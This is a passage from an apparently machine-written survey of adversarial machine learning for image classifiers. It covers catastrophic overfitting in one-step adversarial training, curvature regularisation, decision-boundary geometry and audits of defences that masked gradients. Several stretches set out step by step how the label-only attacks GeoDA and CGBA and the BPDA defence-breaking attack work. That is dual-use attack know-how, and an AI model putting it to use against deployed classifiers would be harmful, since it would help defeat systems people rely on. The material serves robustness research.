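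Random starts were also unreliable at the standard budget. Teymourian and colleagues found that they prevented collapse in a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not in the same network on CIFAR-100 or in a wider network on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD averaged 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 22, which is consistent with only one of three runs avoiding collapse.

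GradAlign succeeded in most of these tests but failed on PathMNIST, where accuracy against PGD stayed below 9 per cent at all five penalty strengths tried. This may be partly because its penalty compares gradients along random directions rather than along the attack direction.

### PertAlign and its warning

Teymourian and colleagues measure the bending in the direction of the attack itself. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient at the start of the one-step attack and the gradient at its end:

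PertAlign = cos( ∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + δ) ),

where x′ is the image after a random start. It adds almost no computation. The attack needs the first gradient anyway, and the weight update on the attacked image yields the second if the program continues the backward pass as far as the input.

For a short step αv, with H for the Hessian and g for the first gradient, they derive

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h_⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖,

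where h_⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The derivation starts from the fact that the gradient changes by about αHv over the step. The part of this change that is parallel to g makes the gradient longer or shorter, and only the perpendicular part turns it. The quantity α‖h_⊥‖ is thus roughly the angle of the turn in radians. A turn of 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, lowers PertAlign to about 0.955.

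PertAlign therefore does not detect bending along the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, it stays at exactly 1 until the step passes the peak at 0.025, then jumps to −1. In thousands of dimensions, the gradient rarely stays along one line, and in practice PertAlign fell towards zero when networks collapsed.

In one CIFAR-10 run that Teymourian and colleagues examined closely, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775. Accuracy against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged about 50 batches later, or about an eighth of an epoch with batches of 128 images. They write that PertAlign gives an earlier warning than other measures, but the GradAlign cosine began to fall at the same batch. PertAlign's clear advantage is that it takes less computation. Two other signals, the share of attacked images whose loss was lower than before the attack and the KL divergence between predictions, changed only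 after the accuracies had diverged.

The warning sign of a collapse is a sudden fall in the cosine during training. A low value alone does not prove a collapse, since a similar cosine was only 0.20 in the more robust of Durgule's two PGD-trained networks.

### SORA's adaptive step

SORA, short for Second-Order Adaptive, uses the two gradients to choose the length of the next attack. Let p be the sign of g, and let g′ be the gradient after a step αp. If the loss is quadratic along p, it peaks at a step of

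α* = α / (1 − r), with r = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁.

r is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.06 ends where the slope is −1.4, and the formula gives 0.06/2.4 = 0.025, which is exactly where the peak is. Unlike PertAlign, r measures bending along the attack direction. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downwards, and SORA uses its longest allowed step.

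The training procedure for each batch is as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget and compute g.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step length at random between 0 and the current α*, and step in the direction of p.
3. Update the weights on the resulting image and keep g′.
4. Mix the new r into a running average with a weight of 5 per cent, and use the average to set α* for the next batch.

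SORA does not clip the perturbation to the budget, so a pixel value can change by up to 24/255 in training when the budget is 8/255. It uses the curvature from previous batches, which avoids a third gradient computation. This delay may not matter much, because after 50 batches new values make up 92 per cent of the running average.

Teymourian and colleagues also replace α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and say that the proof remains valid if the constant is small. But the replacement does change the result. In the example, the formula would give a step of 0.0083, a third of the best step. SORA's step is better understood as a rule of thumb that shortens the attack when the loss bends downwards. With the usual settings, it starts to shorten the attack when r falls below about 0.68.

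The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack for several training methods in their experiments. NuAT and ELLE are one-step methods with different smoothness penalties.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
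| GradAlign | 42.5 | 43.6 | 20.7 | 0.8 |
| N-FGSM | 44.0 | 45.3 | 21.8 | 1.9 |
| NuAT | 45.9 | 7.1 | 22.1 | 10.4 |
| ELLE | 40.6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 34.6 |
| SORA | 43.8 | 45.0 | 21.6 | 35.5 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3 | 42.7 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.2 | 47.2 | 22.9 | 50.7 |

SORA is the only one-step method here that does not fail badly in any column, but it is rarely the most robust. On Tiny ImageNet with the wider network, it scored 14.3 per cent and N-FGSM 16.6, although Teymourian and colleagues say that SORA matches or surpasses the best results across all settings. SORA was six points more accurate than N-FGSM on clean images in that test.

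On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step α* stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches, so SORA amounted to a one-step attack with random step lengths. On PathMNIST, SORA adjusted the step constantly, and removing the adjustment lowered accuracy against PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent. Removing the random step lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points. This small drop is weak support for the idea that varied lengths prevent the collapse, at least when the step already adapts and the attack already has a random start.

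The PathMNIST results may overstate SORA's performance, because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose its settings. With 0.05 instead of 0.02 in the numerator, SORA's accuracy against PGD fell to 19.9 per cent. They also searched for better settings for five competing methods, though. The best N-FGSM setting they found reached 37.1 per cent against PGD on PathMNIST but did nine points worse on CIFAR-10.

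Two-step PGD is a more serious competitor to SORA. It needs three gradient computations per batch instead of two, but it never collapsed in these tests and beat SORA by five points on PathMNIST. Ten-step PGD beat SORA by 15. SORA avoids the collapse with less computation, but it is less robust than multi-step training on a hard dataset.

### Changing the norm of the attack

FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, even where the slope is almost zero. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame the collapse on this mismatch. Their one-step attack is the best linear step under an ℓp norm:

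δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At p = 2 this is FGM, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. Intermediate values shrink the changes to pixels with small slopes.

To choose p, they measure how many pixels contribute meaningfully to the gradient with a participation ratio,

PR = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )².

The participation ratio (PR) ranges from 1, when only one pixel value has a nonzero slope, to the number of dimensions d, when all slopes have equal size. The cosine between the FGM and FGSM directions is √(PR/d). For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and a PR of 300, the cosine is only 0.31. PR dropped sharply when networks collapsed, and the method lowers p for images with a low PR. A setting β controls how far the step turns from FGSM towards FGM.

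This fits well with the overshoot explanation. An FGSM step has Euclidean length ε√d however few pixels matter, while its predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁. For a fixed gradient length and curvature bound, lowering PR from 3,072 to 300 makes the maximum possible quadratic error 3.2 times larger relative to the predicted gain.

The paper's theory fits the collapse less well, because it assumes the loss is convex within the budget. A convex curve that starts with a positive slope never turns down, so a single step cannot overshoot. Mehouachi and Jabari observed convexity emerging during training, but with their own method, which is designed to prevent the collapse.

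A lower p also makes the step shorter. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean length of an FGSM step is 1.74, while that of a step with p = 16 is at most 1.05. In their motivating comparison, training collapsed with ℓ∞ steps at 8/255 and not with ℓ2 steps at 32/255, but the ℓ2 steps were about 14 times shorter. To show that direction matters as well as length, one would need to shorten the FGSM steps to match.

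Mehouachi and Jabari tested their method in the FastAT Benchmark, a common protocol that Pan and Yao published in 2026. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and training time relative to FGSM.

| Training method | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2 | 50.49 | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 54.6 | 50.10 | 1.47 |
| LIET | 56.0 | 49.99 | 1.31 |
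| FGSM-PGI | 55.8 | 49.89 | 1.33 |
| ℓp step, noisy start, consistency term | 56.1 | 49.62 | 1.42 |
| GradAlign | 52.9 | 47.99 | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 53.1 | 47.77 | 0.97 |
| ℓp step alone | 52.0 | 46.77 | 1.02 |
| FGSM, random start | 48.3 | 43.09 | 0.95 |
| SSAT | 51.5 | 38.33 | 1.06 |
| FGSM | 42.5 | 37.28 | 1.00 |

The 49.62 per cent result comes from a version with a noisy start and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the outputs before and after the attack. LIET and FGSM-PGI use the same two kinds of component. The paper's title describes a noiseless solution, but the noiseless version scored 46.77 per cent, one point below N-FGSM.

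In a control experiment that kept the noise and consistency term but replaced the ℓp step with a plain FGSM step, training collapsed in one of three runs, and the other two averaged 49.34 per cent. The ℓp step therefore mainly added stability, along with three points of clean accuracy. It does not always prevent collapse, since the noiseless version collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100.

These scores are not comparable with those in the SORA table. N-FGSM, for example, scores 47.8 per cent here and 44.0 per cent there. The benchmark trains for longer and tests the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on a validation set, which presumably explains why plain FGSM scores 37 per cent instead of zero. Someone who monitors PGD accuracy can stop training before the collapse, but the network then completes only part of the schedule.

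SSAT, by Kim, Lee and Lee, directly tests the overshoot explanation. It tries several fractions of the FGSM step and trains on the most damaging one, so it can detect a peak in the loss partway along the step. SSAT keeps 51 per cent accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38 per cent under AutoAttack, a gap of about 13 points, compared with about five for N-FGSM. Checking points along the step seems to prevent a complete collapse, but some property of the network still causes PGD to miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

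The ℓp method may have a milder form of this problem at large budgets. On a wide network at 16/255, it led N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD but by only three under AutoAttack.

### A learned trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the spectral attack) explain the collapse by what the network learns to recognise, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. Unlearnable data work similarly, except that every training image gets a pattern that matches its correct class. The network learns the patterns and does poorly on images without them.

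On this view, FGSM perturbations act as the patterns. They depend on the correct label and are computed from the network's own gradients, so training can make them easier to recognise. The network then develops one pathway for the image's content and another for the perturbation. PGD images lack the familiar pattern and fool the first pathway, which has never become robust. This is a more natural explanation than a hump in the loss for why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy by 50 points.

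Zhao and colleagues tested the idea at a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that, as printed, favours perturbations that differ from their class average. Without the term, training with random starts ended at 76.6 per cent accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD. With it, the final network had 44.2 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 34.0 per cent under ten-step PGD. Discouraging a pattern common to the class prevented the collapse, at least in this setting. But the term also constrains the network's gradients and may make the loss smoother, so the result doesn't rule out the overshoot explanation.

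Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a stable network but overlapped completely after the collapse. This finding is harder to interpret, because patterns that identify the class should make the groups easier to tell apart. The researchers take the overlap as evidence that the second pathway dominates the gradients, and propose that the class information is a weak component of the perturbations.

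Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, a remedy borrowed from research on backdoors, restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average, borrowed from the same research, had a more lasting effect. These results are consistent with the network having learned a trigger, but they don't establish it, because changing the weights also changes the shape of the loss, which could explain the improvement.

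### Fine-tuning is more stable

Most of these experiments trained networks from random weights. Zhao and Bagchi instead used FGSM to fine-tune an adversarially pretrained Swin transformer on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, and it did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Across several datasets, FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter as long as PGD fine-tuning, and the resulting models were on average only 0.39 points less robust at the smaller budget and 1.39 points less robust at the larger. Random starts and GradAlign brought no improvement, presumably because there was no collapse to prevent.

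When Zhao and Bagchi updated all the weights, signs of overfitting appeared at 12/255, and at 16/255 the network was ten points less robust than with PGD. When they updated only the final layer, training stayed stable up to 32/255. FGSM was still 5.9 points behind PGD at that budget, but they attribute this to a weaker attack rather than to a collapse.

The ResNet-50 they trained from scratch for comparison did collapse at 8/255. The two networks differ in architecture as well as starting weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of robust pretraining. The final-layer result is more informative, since it holds the architecture and pretraining fixed. With all the earlier layers frozen, the network has little freedom either to make its loss more curved or to develop a new detector for perturbations, so both explanations predict that it should be stable.

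### Separating the explanations

The two explanations overlap. If a perturbation along the gradient helps the network recognise the correct class, the loss must first rise and then fall below its starting value, so a trigger of this kind always involves an overshoot. But an overshoot can occur without a pattern shared between images, because the loss could curve separately around each one.

A researcher could distinguish these cases by computing the FGSM perturbation for an image of a cat, adding it to an image of a truck or a plain grey square, and checking whether a collapsed network classifies the result as "cat". If it does so consistently, and a stable network does not, the perturbation works as a trigger. If the perturbation helps the network classify only the image it came from, local bending is the better explanation.

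Knowing the order of events would help identify the cause of the collapse. Gradient alignment starts to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies diverge, but Zhao and colleagues compared perturbations at epochs 5 and 20, before and after a collapse at epoch 13. Testing the class-average patterns after every batch would show whether they become effective before gradient alignment falls. Recording the participation ratio in the same run could show whether gradients concentrate in a few pixels before the loss becomes curved or as a result of the curvature.

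The fine-tuning result lacks a control experiment in which the same transformer gets ordinary pretraining and is then fine-tuned with FGSM at 8/255. If that network collapses, robust pretraining kept the original one stable. If it doesn't, the architecture or pretraining in general is a more likely reason for the stability.

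## Curved losses and decision boundaries in image classifiers

FGSM training can curve a network's loss so strongly that the attack overshoots. Adversarial training with a stronger attack usually flattens the loss instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack. They computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images before and after fine-tuning, and found that the largest had fallen sharply. They attributed the network's robustness to this flattening. Alternatively, curvature may affect only which attacks find the adversarial examples, without changing where those examples are.

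Their accuracy figures give some support to both ideas. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network kept 38.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 0.2 per cent under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9. The network had become far more robust, but also easier to test, since FGSM now overestimated its accuracy by 4 points instead of 38. (Durgule's small clothing classifiers showed the opposite pattern.)

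### Upward and downward bending

Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u its eigenvector. If the loss is quadratic near the image and ν is positive, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the shortest successful perturbation r satisfies

(−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)) / ν ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (−|gᵀu| + √((gᵀu)² + 2νc)) / ν.

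The lower bound has the same form as the distance that Weng and colleagues added to CLEVER. With ‖g‖ and c both equal to 1, it falls from 1 to 0.73 as ν rises from 0 to 1, and to 0.36 at ν = 10. The upper and lower bounds are equal if the gradient lies along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. At ν = 1, a cosine of 0.43 gives bounds of 0.73 and 1.05, so the bounds are much less precise before fine-tuning.

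The theorem covers losses that curve upwards, which brings the decision boundary closer than a linear estimate would place it. Downward curvature along the gradient causes the overshoot that can make FGSM fail. An eigenvalue of large magnitude can therefore indicate either a weakness in the classifier or an obstacle to attacks, depending on its sign.

### Training against curvature

To test their explanation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal vectors z, but estimating it takes many gradients. Their method, CURE, penalises the bending in a single direction:

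‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(∇L(x)) scaled to length 1.

This is the FGSM direction, but CURE does not invite the same collapse as FGSM training, because bending the loss back down would change the gradient and raise the penalty. The step length h grows to 1.5 during training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a step changes each of them by 6.9/255, close to the usual attack budget. (The paper gives a range of 0 to 255, on which the step would be tiny.)

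After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 had 36.3 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, up from zero, and a wider network had 41.4 per cent. Adversarial training gave 43.7 per cent on the ResNet-18 and 45.8 per cent on the wider network. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the fine-tuned wider network's accuracy only to 41.1 per cent, and its accuracy was 44.5 per cent under an attack that estimates slopes without using gradients.

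The success of CURE can be reconciled with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Their argument depends on the slope being steep, and a linear function with a gentle slope is robust.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the Hessian with the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

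γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)| over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the δ with the largest gap, then adds both the gap and the predicted change |δᵀ∇L(x)| to the training loss, each with its own weight. By the triangle inequality, every perturbation within the budget satisfies

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Unlike the theorem behind CURE, this bound does not assume a quadratic loss. It can still be a loose limit on how much an attacker can raise the loss. For the curve t − 20t² and a budget of 0.06, the predicted change is 0.06 and the gap is 0.072, so the bound allows a change of 0.132. The loss falls by 0.132 in the backward direction, but it never rises by more than 0.0125. The trained network also has no guarantee, because a few gradient steps may not find the largest gap.

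On CIFAR-10, LLR's best network had 52.8 per cent accuracy under an attack that tried every wrong class, compared with 49.8 for adversarial training on the same architecture. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training had scored slightly higher, 55.3 against 55.0. With only the linearity term and two search steps, LLR reached 44.5 per cent, whereas adversarial training with two steps scored zero. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0 per cent after 7 hours of training, and adversarial training reached 39.7 after 36 hours. That test covered only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack because it required too much computation. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6 per cent, and LLR was 13 points less accurate on clean images.

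Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the published CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

| Network | Reported accuracy under attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3 | 33.7 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| LLR, WideResNet-40 | 52.81 | 52.84 |

CURE lost about as much accuracy as adversarial training did, so gradient masking can't explain most of its robustness. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 deterministic networks. The exception was LLR, which Qin and colleagues had tested with an attack that required an unusual amount of computation. They also retrained CURE with smooth activations and a different learning-rate schedule, and it reached 45.5 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, so the method can probably do better than it did in the published networks.

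### Measuring the boundary itself

CURE's eigenvalues describe the loss at the image. The decision boundary is some distance away, and its shape can be quite different. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary directly on CIFAR-10. They searched for a perturbation that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where the weight κ comes from a binary search. The perturbation has to change the label, keep all pixel values between 0 and 1, and be perpendicular to every perturbation already found for that image. The first search gives approximately the closest boundary point, the second the closest in a perpendicular direction, and so on. The program stopped after 50 directions for each of 100 images. Each search may miss a shorter perturbation, so the distances are upper bounds.

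The decision boundary was close in many directions. For an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9 per cent along the first direction and 10.5 per cent along the tenth. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, perturbations of length 1 reduced accuracy to 36 per cent along the first direction and 74 per cent along the tenth.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each image's subspace, which contains all combinations of the directions they had found. The average distance to the decision boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions. They regard this as evidence against isolated adversarial examples, such as the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described. The evidence is good for these subspaces, but 50 directions are fewer than 2 per cent of the 3,072 available. They also left out directions in which the boundary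 lay beyond the permitted pixel values, which could be more than half of those sampled on the ordinary network. Including these would probably have raised the average.

To measure curvature, they used the shape operator, which describes how the direction perpendicular to a surface turns as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. Each is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in that direction, and a boundary among CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 of them at each point. If F is the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, the boundary is the surface F = 0. Near a point, one can solve this equation for one pixel value as a function q of the others. The shape operator is then

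−(I + ∇q∇qᵀ)⁻¹ H_q / √(1 + ‖∇q‖²),

where H_q is the Hessian of q. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the surface and its curvature unchanged, which is an advantage over the Hessian of the loss.

Paiton and colleagues say that earlier studies used incorrect formulas, which project the Hessian of F onto the boundary and divide by the gradient's length. They tested two of these on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1/R. At radius 1, the 2016 version by Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten, or 1/n in n dimensions. The formula gets all n − 1 curvatures right but adds a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, and the test averages over all n values, so dropping the zero removes the error.

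The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, is wrong because it leaves out the scaling that gives the perpendicular vector length 1. At radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the true curvature is 0.1, its average error was about 150,000. The omission may be only in the printed formula, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases.

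Their convention makes curvature positive where the boundary bends towards the image, so that its sides partly surround the image. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 away. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who moves sideways never reaches it. If it is an arc of radius 2 with its centre on the image's side, a sideways move of √(2² − 1²) ≈ 1.73 reaches it. The radius can't be less than 1, because another part of the arc would then be less than 1 away. Where curvature is negative, the boundary bulges towards the image and recedes on both sides.

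The curvature measurements cover 50 images with ten directions each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvature. On the ordinary network, the average curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images, with a larger effect close to the images. Curvature was much stronger in the subspaces the search found than in random ones, and the two networks differed less in the random subspaces. A study that samples only random directions would therefore miss most of the change, as in the tests of image encoders under random noise.

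A smaller test on a WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results. The training method mattered more than the architecture. But all these networks classify small images, and each CIFAR-10 result comes from one training run. The curvature analysis also required smooth activations, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

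An attacker who can see only the predicted label has no gradient and has to infer the boundary's direction from repeated queries. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, assume that the boundary is nearly flat. One iteration of their attack works as follows:

1. Start from a point on the boundary. A binary search along a line to any misclassified picture finds the first one.
2. Add random noise to this point many times, and query the label each time.
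3. Add up the noise vectors that gave a wrong label, subtract the others, and scale the result to length 1. This estimates the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Return to the original image and search along the estimated normal until the label changes. The crossing is the next starting point.

One iteration finds the shortest perturbation if the boundary is flat and the estimate of its normal is perfect. If the boundary is curved, the normal at the starting point differs from the normal at the closest point, so the attack needs more iterations. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the attack converges with unlimited queries if the boundary's curvature times its distance from the image is below 1. Spending all the queries on a single iteration gave the worst results in their tests, so they give each iteration about 1.4 times as many queries as the one before.

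Noise in the estimated normal can be a bigger problem than curvature. With N queries in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true normals of a flat boundary is about √(2N/(πd)) when N is much smaller than d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, 10,000 queries give a cosine of only about 0.2. Restricting the query noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns leaves fewer dimensions to search, and it shortened GeoDA's perturbations by about 27 per cent.

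*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati et al., 2023) estimates the normal in the same way but changes the last step. In the plane containing the estimated normal and the line from the original image to the current boundary point, the attack draws a semicircle with that line as its diameter. It tries points on the semicircle at 45, 67.5 and 78.75 degrees from the line, and so on, until the classifier gives the correct label, then locates the crossing by binary search. A crossing must exist because the semicircle starts at a misclassified point and ends at the original image. If the boundary point is a distance D from the original image, a point at angle ψ is D cos ψ from it, so the perturbation never gets longer.

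The semicircle also corrects for errors in the estimated normal. An angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so if the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the closest boundary point in the semicircle's plane. Suppose a flat boundary is 6 from the image, the current boundary point is 10 from the image, and the estimated normal is off by 60 degrees, tilted at right angles to the line from the image to that point. GeoDA has to go 12 along the estimated normal to reach the boundary, which is farther than the current point. CGBA finds a point 8.7 away, so its next iteration can start closer to the image.

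Reza and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet. SurFree, an earlier attack, also searches along a semicircle but chooses the plane at random. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Attack and network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA, ResNet-50 | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree, ResNet-50 | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| CGBA, ResNet-50 | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
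| GeoDA, VGG-16 | 5.74 | 2.49 | 1.63 |
| SurFree, VGG-16 | 6.01 | 1.96 | 0.82 |
| CGBA, VGG-16 | 3.99 | 1.08 | 0.50 |

CGBA beat GeoDA at every query count, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Rahmati and colleagues had earlier reported 8.16, 2.51 and 1.01 for GeoDA on ResNet-50, using different test images. At 20,000 queries, CGBA's perturbations are shorter by a factor of 3.7 or 1.7, depending on which GeoDA figure one uses. Much of the gain seems to come from searching along a semicircle, since SurFree also beats GeoDA at larger query counts without estimating a normal.

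CGBA does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The region with that label can be narrow, and the semicircle may cross its edge far from the best point. A variant, CGBA-H, looks for a misclassified point further along the semicircle and then searches in a straight line from there towards the original image. On ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries, its median perturbation for a chosen label was 56, compared with 79 for CGBA.

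In cross-sections of a few images, Reza and colleagues saw more strongly curved boundaries in these targeted attacks. This seems to conflict with the finding that boundaries between test images are flatter than those near adversarial examples. GeoDA's convergence condition suggests that the explanation is distance, because curvature matters in proportion to it. A targeted attack typically starts at a distance of about 85 from the original image, where even a mild bend is important.

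CGBA also did much better than competing attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its designers tentatively attribute this to the network's flatter decision boundary. If they are right, adversarial training makes a network more robust but also makes this attack's queries more effective.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) still describes CGBA and CGBA-H as the state of the art. Two successors build on their geometry. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates the boundary's curvature during the attack, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves CGBA's search into a compressed latent space.

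### Does curvature cause the vulnerability?

Linear classifiers can also be very fragile, so adversarial examples do not require curvature. A straight FGSM step fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the images, even though the network's loss is strongly curved.

The best evidence that curvature contributes comes from CURE and LLR, because both reduce it deliberately and both produce networks that withstand AutoAttack fairly well. But reducing the curvature of the loss also reduces its slope. Take two classes whose scores are linear in the input, let p be the probability of the correct class, and let b be the length of the gradient of the score difference. Along that gradient, the loss has

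slope (1 − p)b and second derivative p(1 − p)b².

The squared slope is thus (1 − p)/p times the second derivative. If p stays the same, training can lower the loss curvature only by lowering b, which also moves the boundary further away. The boundary in this example is flat throughout, so the gain in robustness does not come from straightening it.

Qin and colleagues prove a general version for cross-entropy loss:

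|δᵀ∇L(x)| ≤ √( (2/p)(γ(ε, x) + e) ),

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation based on the Fisher matrix. They present this as a reason why penalising γ alone can be sufficient. It also means that their experiment can't separate the effect of curvature from that of slope.

Penalising the slope of the loss can also make the loss more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalised only the length of the gradient on ImageNet. The network reached 51.6 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 56.2 per cent for adversarial training, and its linearity error was about a hundredth of an ordinary network's. Adversarial training halved that error again. The paper connects this with the extra robustness, but the error varied widely between images, with a standard deviation at least six times the mean in both networks.

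Similar curvature also does not guarantee similar robustness. CURE and adversarial fine-tuning gave nearly the same Hessian eigenvalues, yet on ResNet-18, CURE's accuracy under attack was seven points lower than that of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings may explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained network in the accuracy test was trained from scratch, while the plotted eigenvalues came from a fine-tuned network.

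The boundary measurements also don't favour the simple explanation that curvature causes the vulnerability. If bending brought the boundary close to images, the curvature near them should be positive, but on ordinary networks the average tended to be negative. A few directions of strongly positive curvature could still matter, because the theorem behind CURE depends on the largest eigenvalue rather than the average. So far, the evidence that curvature determines which attacks succeed is stronger than the evidence that it makes networks vulnerable.

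Comparing two distances for each image could help show whether a classifier's vulnerability comes mostly from steep slopes or from curvature. The first is the ratio behind CLEVER, the score difference divided by the length of its gradient, and the second is the shortest distance an attack finds. If the two are close on ordinary networks, steep slopes account for most of the vulnerability. If the attack distance is much shorter, curvature has brought the boundary closer. Repeating the comparison before and after adversarial training would show how much of the added distance comes from a gentler slope and how much from lower curvature.

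## Audits of defences that looked robust

Many published defences owed their high scores to attacks that had failed, and other researchers later broke them without exceeding the original perturbation budget.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR. All nine claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and how the defence works. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, meaning that at most 9 per cent accuracy remained, and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

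In their audit, Athalye and colleagues distinguished three kinds of misleading gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the defence has no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers, who included Goodfellow, wanted to break the near-linearity that he had blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth substitute, a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that adversarial training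 achieved without the encoding.

Defences that add randomness produce stochastic gradients, because each gradient reflects only one random draw. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, switches off random units in the network. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of 0.031.

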